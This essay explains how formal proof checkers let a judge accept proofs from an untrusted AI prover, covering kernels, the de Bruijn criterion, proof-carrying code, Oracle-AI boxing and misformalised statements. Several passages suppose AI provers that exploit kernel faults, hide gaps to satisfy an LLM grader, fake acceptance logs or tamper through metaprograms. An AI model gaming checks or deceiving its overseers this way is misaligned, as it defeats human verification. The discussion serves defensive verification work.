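# Accepting machine-checked proofs from provers more capable than the judge

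## Background: formal proofs, proof assistants and kernels

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checking the proofs. The first ones date from around 1970. For most of the time since, users wrote the proofs themselves, slowly, and the program caught their mistakes. AI systems now write such proofs too, so people can also use proof assistants to check a proof whose author they have no reason to trust.

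An AI system offers that person a proof that is too long for any available expert to read, or too strange for any of them to follow, and he must decide whether to believe it. The prover is whoever or whatever produced the proof, in this case the AI system. The judge is the person who must accept or reject the result, though a weaker AI system can also fill that role.

Mathematicians faced a version of this problem long before AI. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) sorts well-known theorems by who can verify them. A lay person can follow the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. Fermat's Last Theorem requires a specialist, and the classification of the finite simple groups, whose proof runs to some 10,000 pages, requires a group of specialists. For the four colour theorem, which says that four colours suffice for any map, the paper lists only "Computer".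 Most mathematicians accept results this hard to verify on the word of colleagues. Twelve specialist referees checked Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and few others have gone through it in detail. Colleagues can miss errors, as they did when Kempe published a faulty proof of the four colour theorem in 1879 and nobody noticed for years. A judge with a strange proof from an AI system is worse off, since he may have no colleagues to ask.

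Some teams already let a machine decide whether a proof is correct. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes an AI workflow for verified hardware in which no human reviews any proof and part of the proof assistant Lean is the final check on every mathematical claim. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) concerns the conjecture that three consecutive whole numbers are never all "powerful" (a number is powerful if the square of each of its prime factors also divides it). The result rests on 3,524 separate certificates, which would be tedious to check by eye. Lean has checked all of them.

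### What makes a proof formal

An ordinary published proof aims to persuade trained readers. It skips steps that they can supply, and its certainty depends in the end on their judging each step convincing. A formal proof leaves nothing to that judgement. Its author writes it in a language with an exact grammar and starts from axioms, which are statements that the system accepts without proof. Every later line must come from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules. The rules for "and", which logicians write ∧, are typical:

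- from A and B, infer A ∧ B;
- from A ∧ B, infer A;
- from A ∧ B, infer B.

Whether a line follows by such a rule depends only on the arrangement of the symbols, so a program can check this without using the meanings of A and B. Barendregt and Wiedijk conclude that a procedure can always decide whether a given text is a formal proof of a given statement, although no procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof.

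Writing formal proofs is tedious. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that a person needed about a week to formalise one page of an undergraduate textbook, compared with half a day to write the page well in the ordinary way. Even such a formalisation leaves much for the machine to fill in. Mahboubi (2016) points out in *Machine-checked mathematics* that a proof with every definition and argument expanded down to the foundations would be too boring to produce and would not help a human reader check anything. A proof assistant does both the expansion and the checking.

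A proof assistant checks only what someone has written in its formal language. In the hardware project, Lean checks the step from the specification to the first design files. The team used other tools to show that these files agree with the circuit description in Verilog, a standard hardware language, and that the final circuit agrees with the Verilog. They needed those tools because, in August 2026, no public program could translate arbitrary Verilog code into Lean.

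### One small theorem in Lean

Here is a complete Lean theorem. It states that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold.

```lean
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

Everything before the sign `:=` is the statement. It introduces two propositions, p and q, and a hypothesis p ∧ q named h. The conclusion, q ∧ p, comes after the last colon. The statement of a research-level theorem looks much the same, but it uses words such as "continuous" or "prime" that are formally defined elsewhere. The term *formal statement* covers the line and every definition it depends on, directly or indirectly.

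The word `by` opens the proof, which here is a script of tactics. A tactic is a program that builds part of a formal proof. `constructor` splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The next line proves q from the second half of h, and the last line proves p from the first half.

None of this text is yet a proof in the strict sense. According to the Lean reference manual, a parser first turns the characters into syntax trees, and macro expansion replaces convenient notation with plainer syntax. The elaborator then translates the result into Lean's core language, which is far simpler. It fills in what the user left out, such as the type of each expression, and runs the tactics, which build their parts of the proof. The result is the proof term, the complete low-level proof object. For `and_flip`, it is one short expression that takes `h` apart and joins the halves in the other order. The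 proof term goes to the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that decides whether a formal proof follows the rules of the logic. If the kernel accepts it, later proofs can use the theorem. A large collection of definitions and accepted theorems is called a library. In practice, the Lean work in both 2026 projects depends on mathlib or a similar library, because most interesting statements need one.

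The kernel checks a proof term the same way however it was produced. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, explains that users don't have to trust a tactic, even if it contains bugs, searches blindly or calls a language model, because it must produce a term in the kernel's language and the kernel rejects bad terms. The elaborator differs because it translates the statement as well as the proof. The kernel will reject a garbled proof, but if the elaborator translates the statement in a way the user did not expect, the kernel may accept a valid proof of a different statement.

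Lean users write new tactics in Lean itself. Tactics are one kind of metaprogram, which is code in a proof file that runs while Lean processes the file and can change that processing. This is convenient when users are honest, but it is a risk when the file comes from a prover that might cheat.

A small case shows why the last step has to be a real check. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, the documentation of a teaching system, describes a 2026 audit of a sibling program, Lambda Lab. The program had reported a finished proof of Peirce's law, a formula of classical logic, without a valid one. Four defects together caused the error, but the larger fault was that the program treated the tactic layer's report of success as final.

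### The de Bruijn criterion

The idea of a small separate checker goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Around 1966 he began designing what he called a justification system, which became Automath, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for a computer to verify it. *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, his retrospective account of that work, compares a program that finds proofs to an automated professor, who may choose his topics, and a program that checks them to an automated student, who must digest whatever he gets. De Bruijn wanted a program that checks proofs. He worried about arguments too long for one person to grasp in a limited time, especially those produced by a group, "possibly of both people and machines".

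Automath gives every expression a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof has the type "proof of such-and-such a statement". The machine can therefore store proofs, substitute into them and check them in the same way as it handles numbers. In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting tested the design by translating all of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of analysis into Automath, without simplifying it. The system checked the whole translation. De Bruijn recalled that speed was never a problem, though memory was. The texts have outlasted the original software, and the *aut 4.1 manual* documents a later free checker, written in C, for two of the Automath languages.

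In *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science* (1997), Barendregt turned de Bruijn's practice into a criterion. A complicated computer system that declares a statement correct may have bugs, so he proposed that proof objects "should be public" and written in "such a formalism that a reasonably simple ...". He added, "One should be able to verify the program for this proof-checker 'by hand'." Barendregt and Wiedijk later gave a shorter version, in which a system meets the criterion if it allows "the possibility of independent checking by a small program". The earlier version requires a checker that anyone can inspect, while the later one lets someone who doubts the verdict use a checker they already trust.

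Taken strictly, the de Bruijn criterion requires the prover to hand over the whole low-level proof. A report that it found one is not enough, and neither is the tactic script, which cannot be interpreted without the tactics. De Bruijn disliked what he called black box systems, which establish that a gap can be filled and then discard the proof. The format must also be simple enough that the checker does little more than match lines against rules. Some systems relax this requirement and let the checker carry out computations as well. Barendregt and Wiedijk defend this, arguing that the basic steps of computation are themselves simple.

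Finally, a person must be able to read the whole checker and find it correct. Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines. *On Kernel Size*, a web note that reproduces Barendregt's passage, uses a rule of thumb of 20 bugs per thousand lines to set 441 lines as the limit for a program that might be free of bugs. The argument is loose, since the same rate implies nearly nine bugs in 441 lines, but it gives an idea of the scale. The criterion doesn't limit the length of the proof or require anyone to understand the proof.

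Sources disagree on which systems meet the de Bruijn criterion. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of software verification, counts Isabelle and HOL Light among those that do. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) lists Isabelle and HOL as having a kernel but no proof objects. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, treats Isabelle's design as an alternative to the criterion. The Rocq manual describes the criterion as keeping a small, well-delimited body of trusted code inside a larger system, and does not mention public proof objects. For a judge who distrusts the prover, the stricter reading, which requires public proof objects, is the useful one because he can check a proof object on his own machine. If he has only a small kernel inside someone else's program, he still has to rely on that program.

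### Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light

Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013. According to the Lean manual, the project aims to combine a small kernel that others can reimplement with the convenience of automatic solvers. Lean can export its proofs, and outsiders can write an external checker, a separate program that rechecks them. *Type Checking in Lean 4* warns that writing one is "not an afternoon project".

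Rocq, formerly Coq, descends from Automath. Its kernel checks terms of the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, a logic in which definitions, programs and proofs are all written in the same language. A formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq already existed when Barendregt and Wiedijk wrote.

Isabelle comes from another early system, LCF, and its users mostly work in higher-order logic, which allows statements about all sets or all functions as well as about all numbers. Its proof language, Isar, is fairly easy to read. By 2005, users had written an Isabelle proof of the prime number theorem that was almost thirty thousand lines long.

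HOL Light belongs to the same family and is known for its very small kernel, which is several hundred lines of code in the programming language OCaml. HOL Light and Isabelle both follow the LCF architecture, in which the programming language's type system ensures that only the kernel can create objects of type "theorem".

### What the judge must still get right

Everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable makes up the trusted computing base. The word "trusted" misleads a little. As *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes, such code need not deserve anyone's trust; it is simply the code whose errors matter. The kernel belongs to this base, and so do several things outside it. The judge meets them in roughly this order:

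1. He needs a reason to rely on the check at all, given that he understands neither the proof nor, perhaps, the prover.
2. The formal statement must express what he meant. If the definition of integer multiplication in the system is not really integer multiplication, to take the example in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026), a theorem about it is worth little, however sound the proof. A statement that fails in this way is a misformalisation.
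3. The logic must be sound, and he should know what the kernel tests when it accepts a term.
4. The proof may use only axioms that he is willing to grant. Both main theorems in the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh work depend on Lean's three standard axioms and no others.
5. The file must not trick him or tamper with the check. Lean's developers, in the Lean manual, class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code for this purpose, whatever the AI system's intentions.
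6. The kernel must be free of soundness bugs, faults that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) calls the de Bruijn criterion only a first step towards safety, because somebody still has to show that the kernel is right. Beneath the kernel lie a compiler, an operating system and a machine. De Bruijn saw no way to an absolute guarantee, though he thought computers better than people at mechanical checking in every respect.

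## Why a judge can accept a proof he cannot follow

When the kernel accepts a proof, the judge can argue from four premises:

1. The logic is sound. Every statement that follows from the permitted axioms by its rules is true.
2. The kernel implements the logic. It accepts a proof term only if the term is a correct derivation of the statement.
3. The formal statement expresses what the judge means.
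4. The kernel has accepted a proof term for that formal statement.

Therefore, what the judge means is true.

The kernel accepts only correct derivations, and it accepted this proof term, so a correct derivation of the formal statement exists. The logic is sound, so the formal statement is true. That statement expresses what the judge means, so he learns that his own claim is true without seeing why the theorem holds.

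The kernel has to be right only when it accepts a proof. A kernel that rejects good proofs wastes time, but it does not mislead anyone about the theorem. The judge learns very little about the theorem from a rejection, because the kernel may have rejected a good proof, or the proof may be broken even though the theorem is true.

None of the premises is about the prover. The prover may be far more capable than the judge, or it may guess at random. It may have every reason to deceive him, and it may have found the proof by a method that nobody can reconstruct. For example, suppose a stranger claims that 8,051 is not a prime number and gives 83 × 97 as his evidence. One multiplication proves the claim, whoever he is and however he found the factors. Finding them takes longer, because someone who divides 8,051 by each prime in turn succeeds only at the twenty-third.

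The gap between finding and checking is much wider for proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that a proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length allowed, while checking one candidate can take time proportional to its length. Their example is a verifier for Metamath, a proof language with very simple rules, written in only 300 lines of Python. In a toy language with two symbols, there are 2^40 strings of 40 symbols, about a trillion, and a checker can read any one of them in 40 steps. A prover that can split the proof into two lemmas of 20 symbols each has only 2 × 2^20 strings to try, about two million. Better provers shorten the search in ways like this, and the checker doesn't have to change.

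Checking is fast only relative to the length of the proof. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, note that there is no fixed limit to how many times longer than a statement its shortest proof can be. Some true statements therefore have no proof short enough for any real machine to check. The judge gets no verdict on these statements, which is better than a wrong one.

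The judge can disregard the prover's honesty only if the prover supplies nothing except the proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) specifies what else must come from a trusted source: the axioms and rules, the statement to be proved, and every definition on which that statement depends. An adversary who could add an axiom could add one that proves everything, and if he could choose the statement, he could substitute an irrelevant or vacuous theorem. The prover may invent further definitions and lemmas for use inside the proof, because the checker tests each of them before relying on it.

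The judge should also run the check himself, or get someone he trusts to run it, because a prover could fake a log file showing that the kernel accepted the proof. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, describes a similar problem with probabilistic proofs, in which coin tosses decide what to test. The person who tosses the coin may believe the result, but a written record of the tosses convinces nobody, since its author could have made it up.

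### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out much of this for programs from untrusted sources. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code*, a paper from the late 1990s, considers a host computer that receives a program from a stranger, perhaps only as binary code. The host sets a safety policy in advance. The program's producer must send a proof that the program obeys the policy, and the host checks the proof before running the program. The host needs no cryptography or outside party to do this. Unlike a digital signature, which would identify the program's author, the proof establishes something about the program's behavior.

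The host must still trust its own checker, and early checkers were large. *Foundational Proof Checkers with Small Witnesses*, by Wu, Appel and Stump, compares Necula's checker with the one Appel's group built for programs on the Sparc processor.

| | Necula's checker | Appel and colleagues' checker |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted lines of code in C | about 25,200 | 803 |
| Trusted lines of axioms, rules and specification | about 700 | 1,865 |
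| Total | about 26,000 | 2,668 |
| Size of the proof compared with the program | about one eighth | about 1,000 times |

Most of Necula's code was a component that read the machine code and computed the formula the producer had to prove. His checker also took the rules of its type system as axioms, and other researchers later showed that one of the rules in SpecialJ, a Java system with this design, was unsound. Appel's group removed the large component and proved its typing rules as lemmas, so nobody had to take them on trust.

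The remaining trusted part was mostly the statement of the theorem. To state that a program never executes an illegal instruction and never touches memory outside its allotted range, the group had to define what the processor's instructions do. The resulting specification was more than twice as long as the kernel, the program that checks proofs against it. A judge who worried only about the kernel would have overlooked most of what he was trusting in this system.

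For a rough idea of how much the smaller size helps, Appel and colleagues cite a finding that early Java-enabled web browsers averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 26,000 lines would contain eight or nine such bugs, and 2,668 lines would contain just under one. The smaller size is a real improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the code has no such bugs.

The small checker required large proofs, which made the prototype impractical. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding 244 lines of trusted code. In their design, the producer sends his own efficient checking rules and proofs that the rules are sound. The host checks those proofs once, installs the rules, and can then accept much shorter proofs about individual programs.

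### The argument in AI safety

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, applies the idea to an AI system that may be hostile. In its dialogue, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob looks for ways it could still do harm. Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, then limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that it could still use the answers to steer the future. Finally, she lets it output only proofs, in standard set theory, of theorems people chose beforehand. A verifier turns the proof into a 0 or a 1, and then thermite destroys the verifier.

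Bob agrees that this might work, but he now finds the machine useless. The mathematicians he has in mind, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spend most of their effort thinking up theorems. He guesses that if they had had such a box from the start, their field would be only a week or a month ahead. If the AI could also suggest the theorems, it would regain the rich channel of influence that Alice had taken away.

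Bob's complaint is fair for a group that does not yet know what it wants to prove. It has less force when the theorem is stated in advance, as with a famous conjecture or the safety policy of a host computer. A comment below the dialogue raises the separate problem that an AI that sometimes declines to answer can still cause trouble. The kernel ensures that what it accepts is true, but it does not control which truths the prover chooses to prove and which it withholds.

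*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) surveyed research problems related to such question-answering systems. Tegmark and Omohundro made the largest claim for the argument. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that have a proof of compliance with a safety specification, and they point out that such proofs can be validated whether or not the AI that wrote them is well-disposed to people. In their proposal, an AI may write the program and the proof but not the checker, and people keep control of the specification, with AI assistance.

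Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they conclude, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find that way. But the theorem relates statements to formal models. It does not show that a formal model fits a drone or a DNA synthesiser, and Pollack had already observed that we can never model the physical world completely. This difficulty affects the third of the four premises, that the formal statement matches what the judge means. It is less of a problem for a judge with a conjecture about prime numbers, because his claim has no physical part.

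Lean's chief architect, de Moura, also stresses its small kernel and independently checkable proofs. The leading example in his March 2026 slides, *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), is zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving converted zlib to Lean, and the converted code passed the test suite. The AI then proved the code correct for every possible input. Users don't need to read the proof, but they do need to read the theorem to find out what "correct" covers.

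### Judges who read informal proofs

A judge without a formal proof has to read an ordinary one or rely on somebody who has. Science (2005) describes a case in which even expert readers could not check a proof thoroughly. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that grocers stack oranges in the densest possible way. Twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and then gave up, telling the editor they were only "99 percent" certain it was correct. Asperti and colleagues explain that the proof involved a great deal of computation and many low-level parts with no general idea behind them. Hales then started a project called Flyspeck to check the proof formally.

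Readers can also miss a mistake they badly want to find. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes an American and a Japanese group who published contradictory results about the same topological object. One proof had to be wrong, so the groups exchanged proofs, but neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese group reconsidered only when a third group obtained the American result by another method.

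A language model that grades informal proofs is faster than a human referee and does not get tired, but like a referee, it judges whether a written argument establishes its conclusion. Its errors therefore depend partly on how the prover writes. Training a prover to satisfy such a grader rewards any proof the grader accepts, including one with a gap hidden by good writing. A kernel does not have this weakness, because writing style does not affect its checks. It can still have faults, however, and a prover may exploit them.

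Paulson (2023) writes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that, in his experience, getting a machine to accept a proof is much harder than convincing a knowledgeable mathematician.

### How small faults come to matter

Suppose that on a given attempt the prover finds a valid proof with probability t, and with probability f produces an invalid one that gets through because of some fault. Otherwise the judge accepts nothing. Then an accepted proof is valid with probability

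t / (t + f).

Suppose f = 0.0001, or one false acceptance in ten thousand attempts. If the theorem is easy for the prover, with t = 0.5, an accepted proof is valid with probability 0.5/0.5001, or 99.98 percent. If the theorem is so hard that t is also 0.0001, that probability drops to 50 percent, even though the checker and its rate of false acceptances are the same. The table adds a less reliable judge with f = 0.01, a value chosen only for comparison.

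| Probability that an accepted proof is valid | Easy theorem (t = 0.5) | Hard theorem (t = 0.0001) |
|---|---|---|
| f = 0.0001 | 99.98% | 50% |
| f = 0.01 | about 98% | about 1% |

The two judges look almost equally good on easy theorems, so a team that tested its checker only on exercises would learn little about how much to trust it on an open problem.

The difficulty becomes more pressing as the prover searches more. Assume that attempts are independent and that the prover stops at the first accepted proof. If t and f are both 0.0001, it gets a proof accepted within 10,000 attempts about 86 percent of the time, and half of those proofs are invalid. If the statement is false, t is zero and every accepted proof is invalid, but the prover still gets one within 10,000 attempts about 63 percent of the time. An AI system can make that many attempts, which a person writing proofs by hand would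 never do.

The probability f depends on whether the kernel has a fault and on how likely this prover is to find it. People who write ordinary mathematics may use a faulty kernel for years without triggering the fault. A prover that tries millions of strange terms, or that its developers have trained only to get proofs accepted, is more likely to find it. So the prover's skill matters when one of the four premises is false, even though it appears in none of them. If all four hold, f is zero and an accepted proof is valid however small t is.

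A mistake in the formal statement can do more damage than a fault in the kernel. If someone tries to formalise a hard conjecture but mistakenly writes down an easy statement, the prover can find a valid proof of the wrong theorem on nearly every attempt, so f is close to 1 for the conjecture the judge had in mind.

All this suggests that the judge should check more carefully when the theorem is harder to prove. If the kernel accepts a proof of a routine lemma that the prover could be expected to manage, he needs to do little more. But for a conjecture that no one has been able to prove for a century, he should also recheck the statement and run the proof through a second, independent kernel.

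### Proof as a social process

De Millo and colleagues wrote against program verification, but their argument applies to any proof that nobody reads. They say a proof is a message that a mathematician tells a colleague, who tells others. Referees read it, readers restate it in their own terms, and others generalise the theorem or use it in their own work. People come to believe the proof through this process. Formal verifications are too long and dull for people to treat this way, so a person can only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all."

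Pollack accepts the first half of this argument, that mathematicians come to believe theorems through social mechanisms, but rejects the second. He proposes applying those mechanisms to the checker. Colleagues can read a small checker, argue about it and try it on known examples. In *More on conclusiveness of proofs*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he adds that if the rules are few and simple enough, colleagues and referees can each write their own checker. What they learn about a checker also carries over to every later proof in the same logic, whereas the referees of an informal proof have to start again with the next one.

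De Millo and colleagues also doubted that formal proofs of useful size could exist. They cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take two thousand pages starting from set theory and elementary analysis, and would be almost inconceivably long starting from first principles. Asperti and colleagues answer that nobody has to write out a proof in full. A formal proof can use earlier theorems, as an ordinary one does, and the machine checks it piece by piece. They compare the fully expanded proof to the machine code that a compiler produces, which hardly anyone reads either. By 2009 they could point to verified compilers and verified parts of operating systems, although De Millo and colleagues had predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real program.

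Other parts of the 1979 paper have lasted better. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so no formal proof can cover the step from one to the other. Asperti and colleagues accept this and, following an earlier reply by Maurer, treat that step as a separate, informal task. De Millo and colleagues also noticed that a specification is a weaker test once its writers have adjusted it to suit the program. A theorem would likewise become a weaker test if the prover could keep revising it until a proof went through. De Millo and colleagues also describe what they call the Titanic effect, in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its redundant safeguards, and when it does fail, it fails badly. A judge who trusts one kernel absolutely would be making the same mistake.

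Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who wrote a *Letter to the Editor* in reply the same year, later commented that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions from them, which seems about right. The paper also cites the mathematician Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one that makes us wiser. A judge who accepts a proof because the kernel accepted it knows that the theorem is true but may not understand why.

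### Who checks the checker?

If the judge trusts a proof because a program has checked it, he needs some reason to trust the program, and then the compiler, operating system and machine beneath it. Pollack addresses this regress by first separating the question of whether the files contain a derivation in the stated logic from the question of whether the theorem derived is the one claimed. A machine can answer only the first question.

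The judge can come to believe the machine's answer by reading and understanding a simple checker. He then has the same sort of evidence as someone who has read a proof, except that he has understood a mechanism for checking proofs rather than the proof itself. This helps only if the checker is easier to read than the proof. Pollack reports that J Moore, who helped make the prover NQTHM, remarked that for a long time anyone who doubted its results would have done better to read all the proofs, because the program was longer than the proofs.

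Pollack argues that the judge can guard against faults in the layers beneath the checker by compiling it with different compilers and running it on different machines. A fault in one platform is unlikely to make the checker accept a bad proof, and Pollack finds it not credible that independent platforms would produce the same error. A bug in the checker itself would persist across all of them, so he thinks the effort should go into getting the checker right.

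He also identifies an often overlooked weak point in the software that prints formulas. The judge reads a formula on a screen, while the checker works on an internal structure. If the printing software misrepresents that structure, the judge may approve a theorem that the checker never checked. The judge therefore has to trust the printing software too, however small the kernel is.

Pollack does not claim to have stopped the regress. He concedes that machine-checked mathematics depends on empirical knowledge about physical machines, which he thinks informal mathematics does not need. But he argues that the reader of an informal proof cannot be certain either, since everyone has at some time believed a proof and later found a mistake in it. In either case the judge has to stop checking somewhere, and with a small checker he can stop at a program that he and others have read, running on machines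 that many people use every day.

### Are stored certificates complete proofs?

Andrej Bauer raised a different doubt in *What is a formal proof?*, a 2016 post on his blog, Mathematics and Computation. According to Bauer, the compiled files of Coq (now Rocq) leave out large parts of the reasoning about equality, so they are not the proof objects that the de Bruijn criterion requires. They contain something closer to instructions from which the checker can rebuild the proof. To show that 200 × 300 = 60,000, for instance, a file may record only that both sides compute to the same number, and the kernel then has to do the multiplication. The complete derivation exists only as the steps the checker performs while it runs.

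Bauer was not troubled by this, since anyone who wants to go through the derivation again can rerun the program. But Günter Rote, commenting on the post, wanted every system to meet the strict form of the criterion, with complete proofs that a program could check in linear time. He rejected the idea that complete proofs are too big to send to anyone. He noted that Flyspeck had produced a low-level record of its proof that was about 100 megabytes compressed, and that people reported it ran much faster than the original scripts.

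Bauer replied that full derivations add no confidence, because checking a step is exactly as complicated as computing it. He thinks confidence comes from an independent implementation of the kernel instead. Paulson also disagrees with people who look down on systems that store no proof objects, and remarks that Coq users themselves have many tricks for keeping such objects small.

However, Bauer was writing about mathematicians who cooperate, and he treated adversarial uses such as proof-carrying code separately. In those uses, the recipient may have to worry about a proof that keeps his machine busy forever, so Bauer suggested accepting only proofs in a restricted form, for example with an explicit low limit on checking time. Another commenter thought a cancel button would be enough.

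When an untrusted AI prover supplies an abbreviated certificate, the four premises still hold as long as the judge's own kernel carries out the missing steps. But the more the certificate leaves out, the more the kernel must compute, and the premise that the kernel implements the logic must then cover those computations as well as the matching of each step to a rule.

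## Fixing the statement before looking at the proof

The kernel checks the proof only against the formal statement, so it can't detect whether that statement matches the claim the judge had in mind. That claim is in English or in his head, and no program can compare the formal statement with it until somebody formalizes it, which is the step in doubt. The judge could write a second formal version and prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. That would catch a mistake he made in only one of them, but he would still have to check whether either version matches the claim he had in mind.

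So the judge has to compare the formal statement with his claim himself, and even careful people often get statements wrong. Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems stated in Lean, held 3,604 statements in October 2026. By then its maintainers had merged 511 corrections of misformalisations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026).

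### Writing and testing a statement

The judge can work in this order:

1. He writes the formal statement himself, or reads and approves one, before anyone looks for a proof.
2. He reads every definition that the statement depends on.
3. He proves sanity theorems, small theorems that should hold if a definition means what he thinks it means.
4. He tries special cases of the whole statement, above all the smallest ones, such as zero, one or the empty set.
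5. He tries to prove the negation of the statement, and to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses.

One example is the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh conjecture that three consecutive whole numbers can never all be powerful. A judge might write it as follows, where `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

```lean
def IsPowerful (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → p ∣ n → p ^ 2 ∣ n

theorem no_three_powerful (n : ℕ) :
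    ¬ (IsPowerful (n - 1) ∧ IsPowerful n ∧ IsPowerful (n + 1)) := by
  sorry
```

The definition is right, and the judge can prove as sanity theorems that 72 is powerful and 12 is not (3 divides 12, but 9 does not). But the theorem below it is false. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so Lean sets 0 − 1 equal to 0. When n = 0, the three numbers n − 1, n and n + 1 are 0, 0 and 1. Every prime square divides 0, and no prime divides 1, so all three count as powerful. The judge would find the fault at once by trying n = 0, and a prover would find it if he asked for a disproof. He can repair the statement by using n, n + 1 and n + 2.

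The statement has to be settled before the proof because a system that works on both may change the statement so that the proof checks. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose so that the sizes of two matrices no longer matched. Lean would not compile a faithful translation of the error, so the tool's repair loop corrected the error, even though it was prompted to keep the student's meaning.

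Some users of AI provers already take this precaution. The mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, to formalise a proof for Erdős problem 367. He formalised the final statement by hand to guard against exploits by the AI, according to an account in FeedBagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. People also wrote the formal statements for AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, at the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad.

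Reading the definitions can take much longer than reading the theorem. Browning and colleagues spent ten months stating the main results of 50 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* in Lean. They used mathlib's definitions wherever they could, because its community had already reviewed them, and gave their own definitions extra review. Some papers did not make clear which definition was meant. "Fourier transform", for instance, can mean an explicit function or a more general object called a distribution, and authors may rely on experts to know which. When the intended statement was unclear, the team asked the paper's authors.

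Sanity theorems matter most when the definitions are new. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem about "liquid" vector spaces that he had proved with Dustin Clausen. Johan Commelin led the resulting project, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which finished in July 2022. The theorem takes a few lines to state, but those lines depend on many layers of definitions, several of which the team had to build. So alongside the proof, the team kept a folder of examples that proved familiar facts about the objects in the statement.

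Their theorem says that certain groups, called Ext groups, are all zero. If a faulty definition had made every Ext group zero, the theorem would have been trivially true, so a useful sanity theorem gives an example of an Ext group that isn't zero. In general, examples can't prove that a definition is right unless they determine the object completely. Showing that the real numbers form a complete ordered field does determine them, because any two complete ordered fields are the same up to renaming their elements.

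For the last step, the judge can use a prover he does not trust, because the kernel checks a disproof like any other proof. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses this approach in a set of open conjectures stated in Lean, where a model must prove either the conjecture or its negation. A similar test works for questions with a single answer. If a prover can prove two different answers correct, the formal statement is wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applied this test to statements written by GPT-5.6 Sol and flagged 1.8 percent of the problems. Among the flagged statements by weaker models, two AI graders at first agreed that 17 were faithful. They changed their verdict on all 17 when told that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers.

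### The usual faults

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) collects faulty statements from benchmarks, the sets of problems used to score AI provers. In one problem, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is coloured red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the formal statement was false.

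Leaving out a hypothesis makes a statement stronger than the author meant, and sometimes the stronger statement is true. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a textbook exercise whose formal version omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension, which they write that the theorem needs. But the exercise only requires a complement to a subspace, and every subspace of any vector space has one under the axiom of choice, which mathlib uses. The formal statement is unfaithful, but a proof of it would still prove everything the judge asked for.

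An omission in the conclusion makes the theorem too easy to prove. Another exercise asks for a proof that a group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p dividing 312. The formal version did not require p to be prime, so a prover could take p = 1 and the subgroup with one element. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, found related faults in AI agents' formalisations of textbooks, including omitted parts of theorems and extra hypotheses that weakened the result. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) gives an example from the ProofNet benchmark in which a statement meant for real and complex vector spaces covered only complex ones.

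Contradictory hypotheses are worse, because any conclusion follows from them. Logicians call a theorem with such hypotheses *vacuous*. One Olympiad problem concerns an infinite word in two letters that repeats with minimal period N. To express "minimal", the formal version required that no number smaller than N be a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every word, since shifting a word by 0 places changes nothing. The hypothesis therefore contradicted itself, so a model could prove the theorem without any argument about words, and the kernel correctly accepted the proof.

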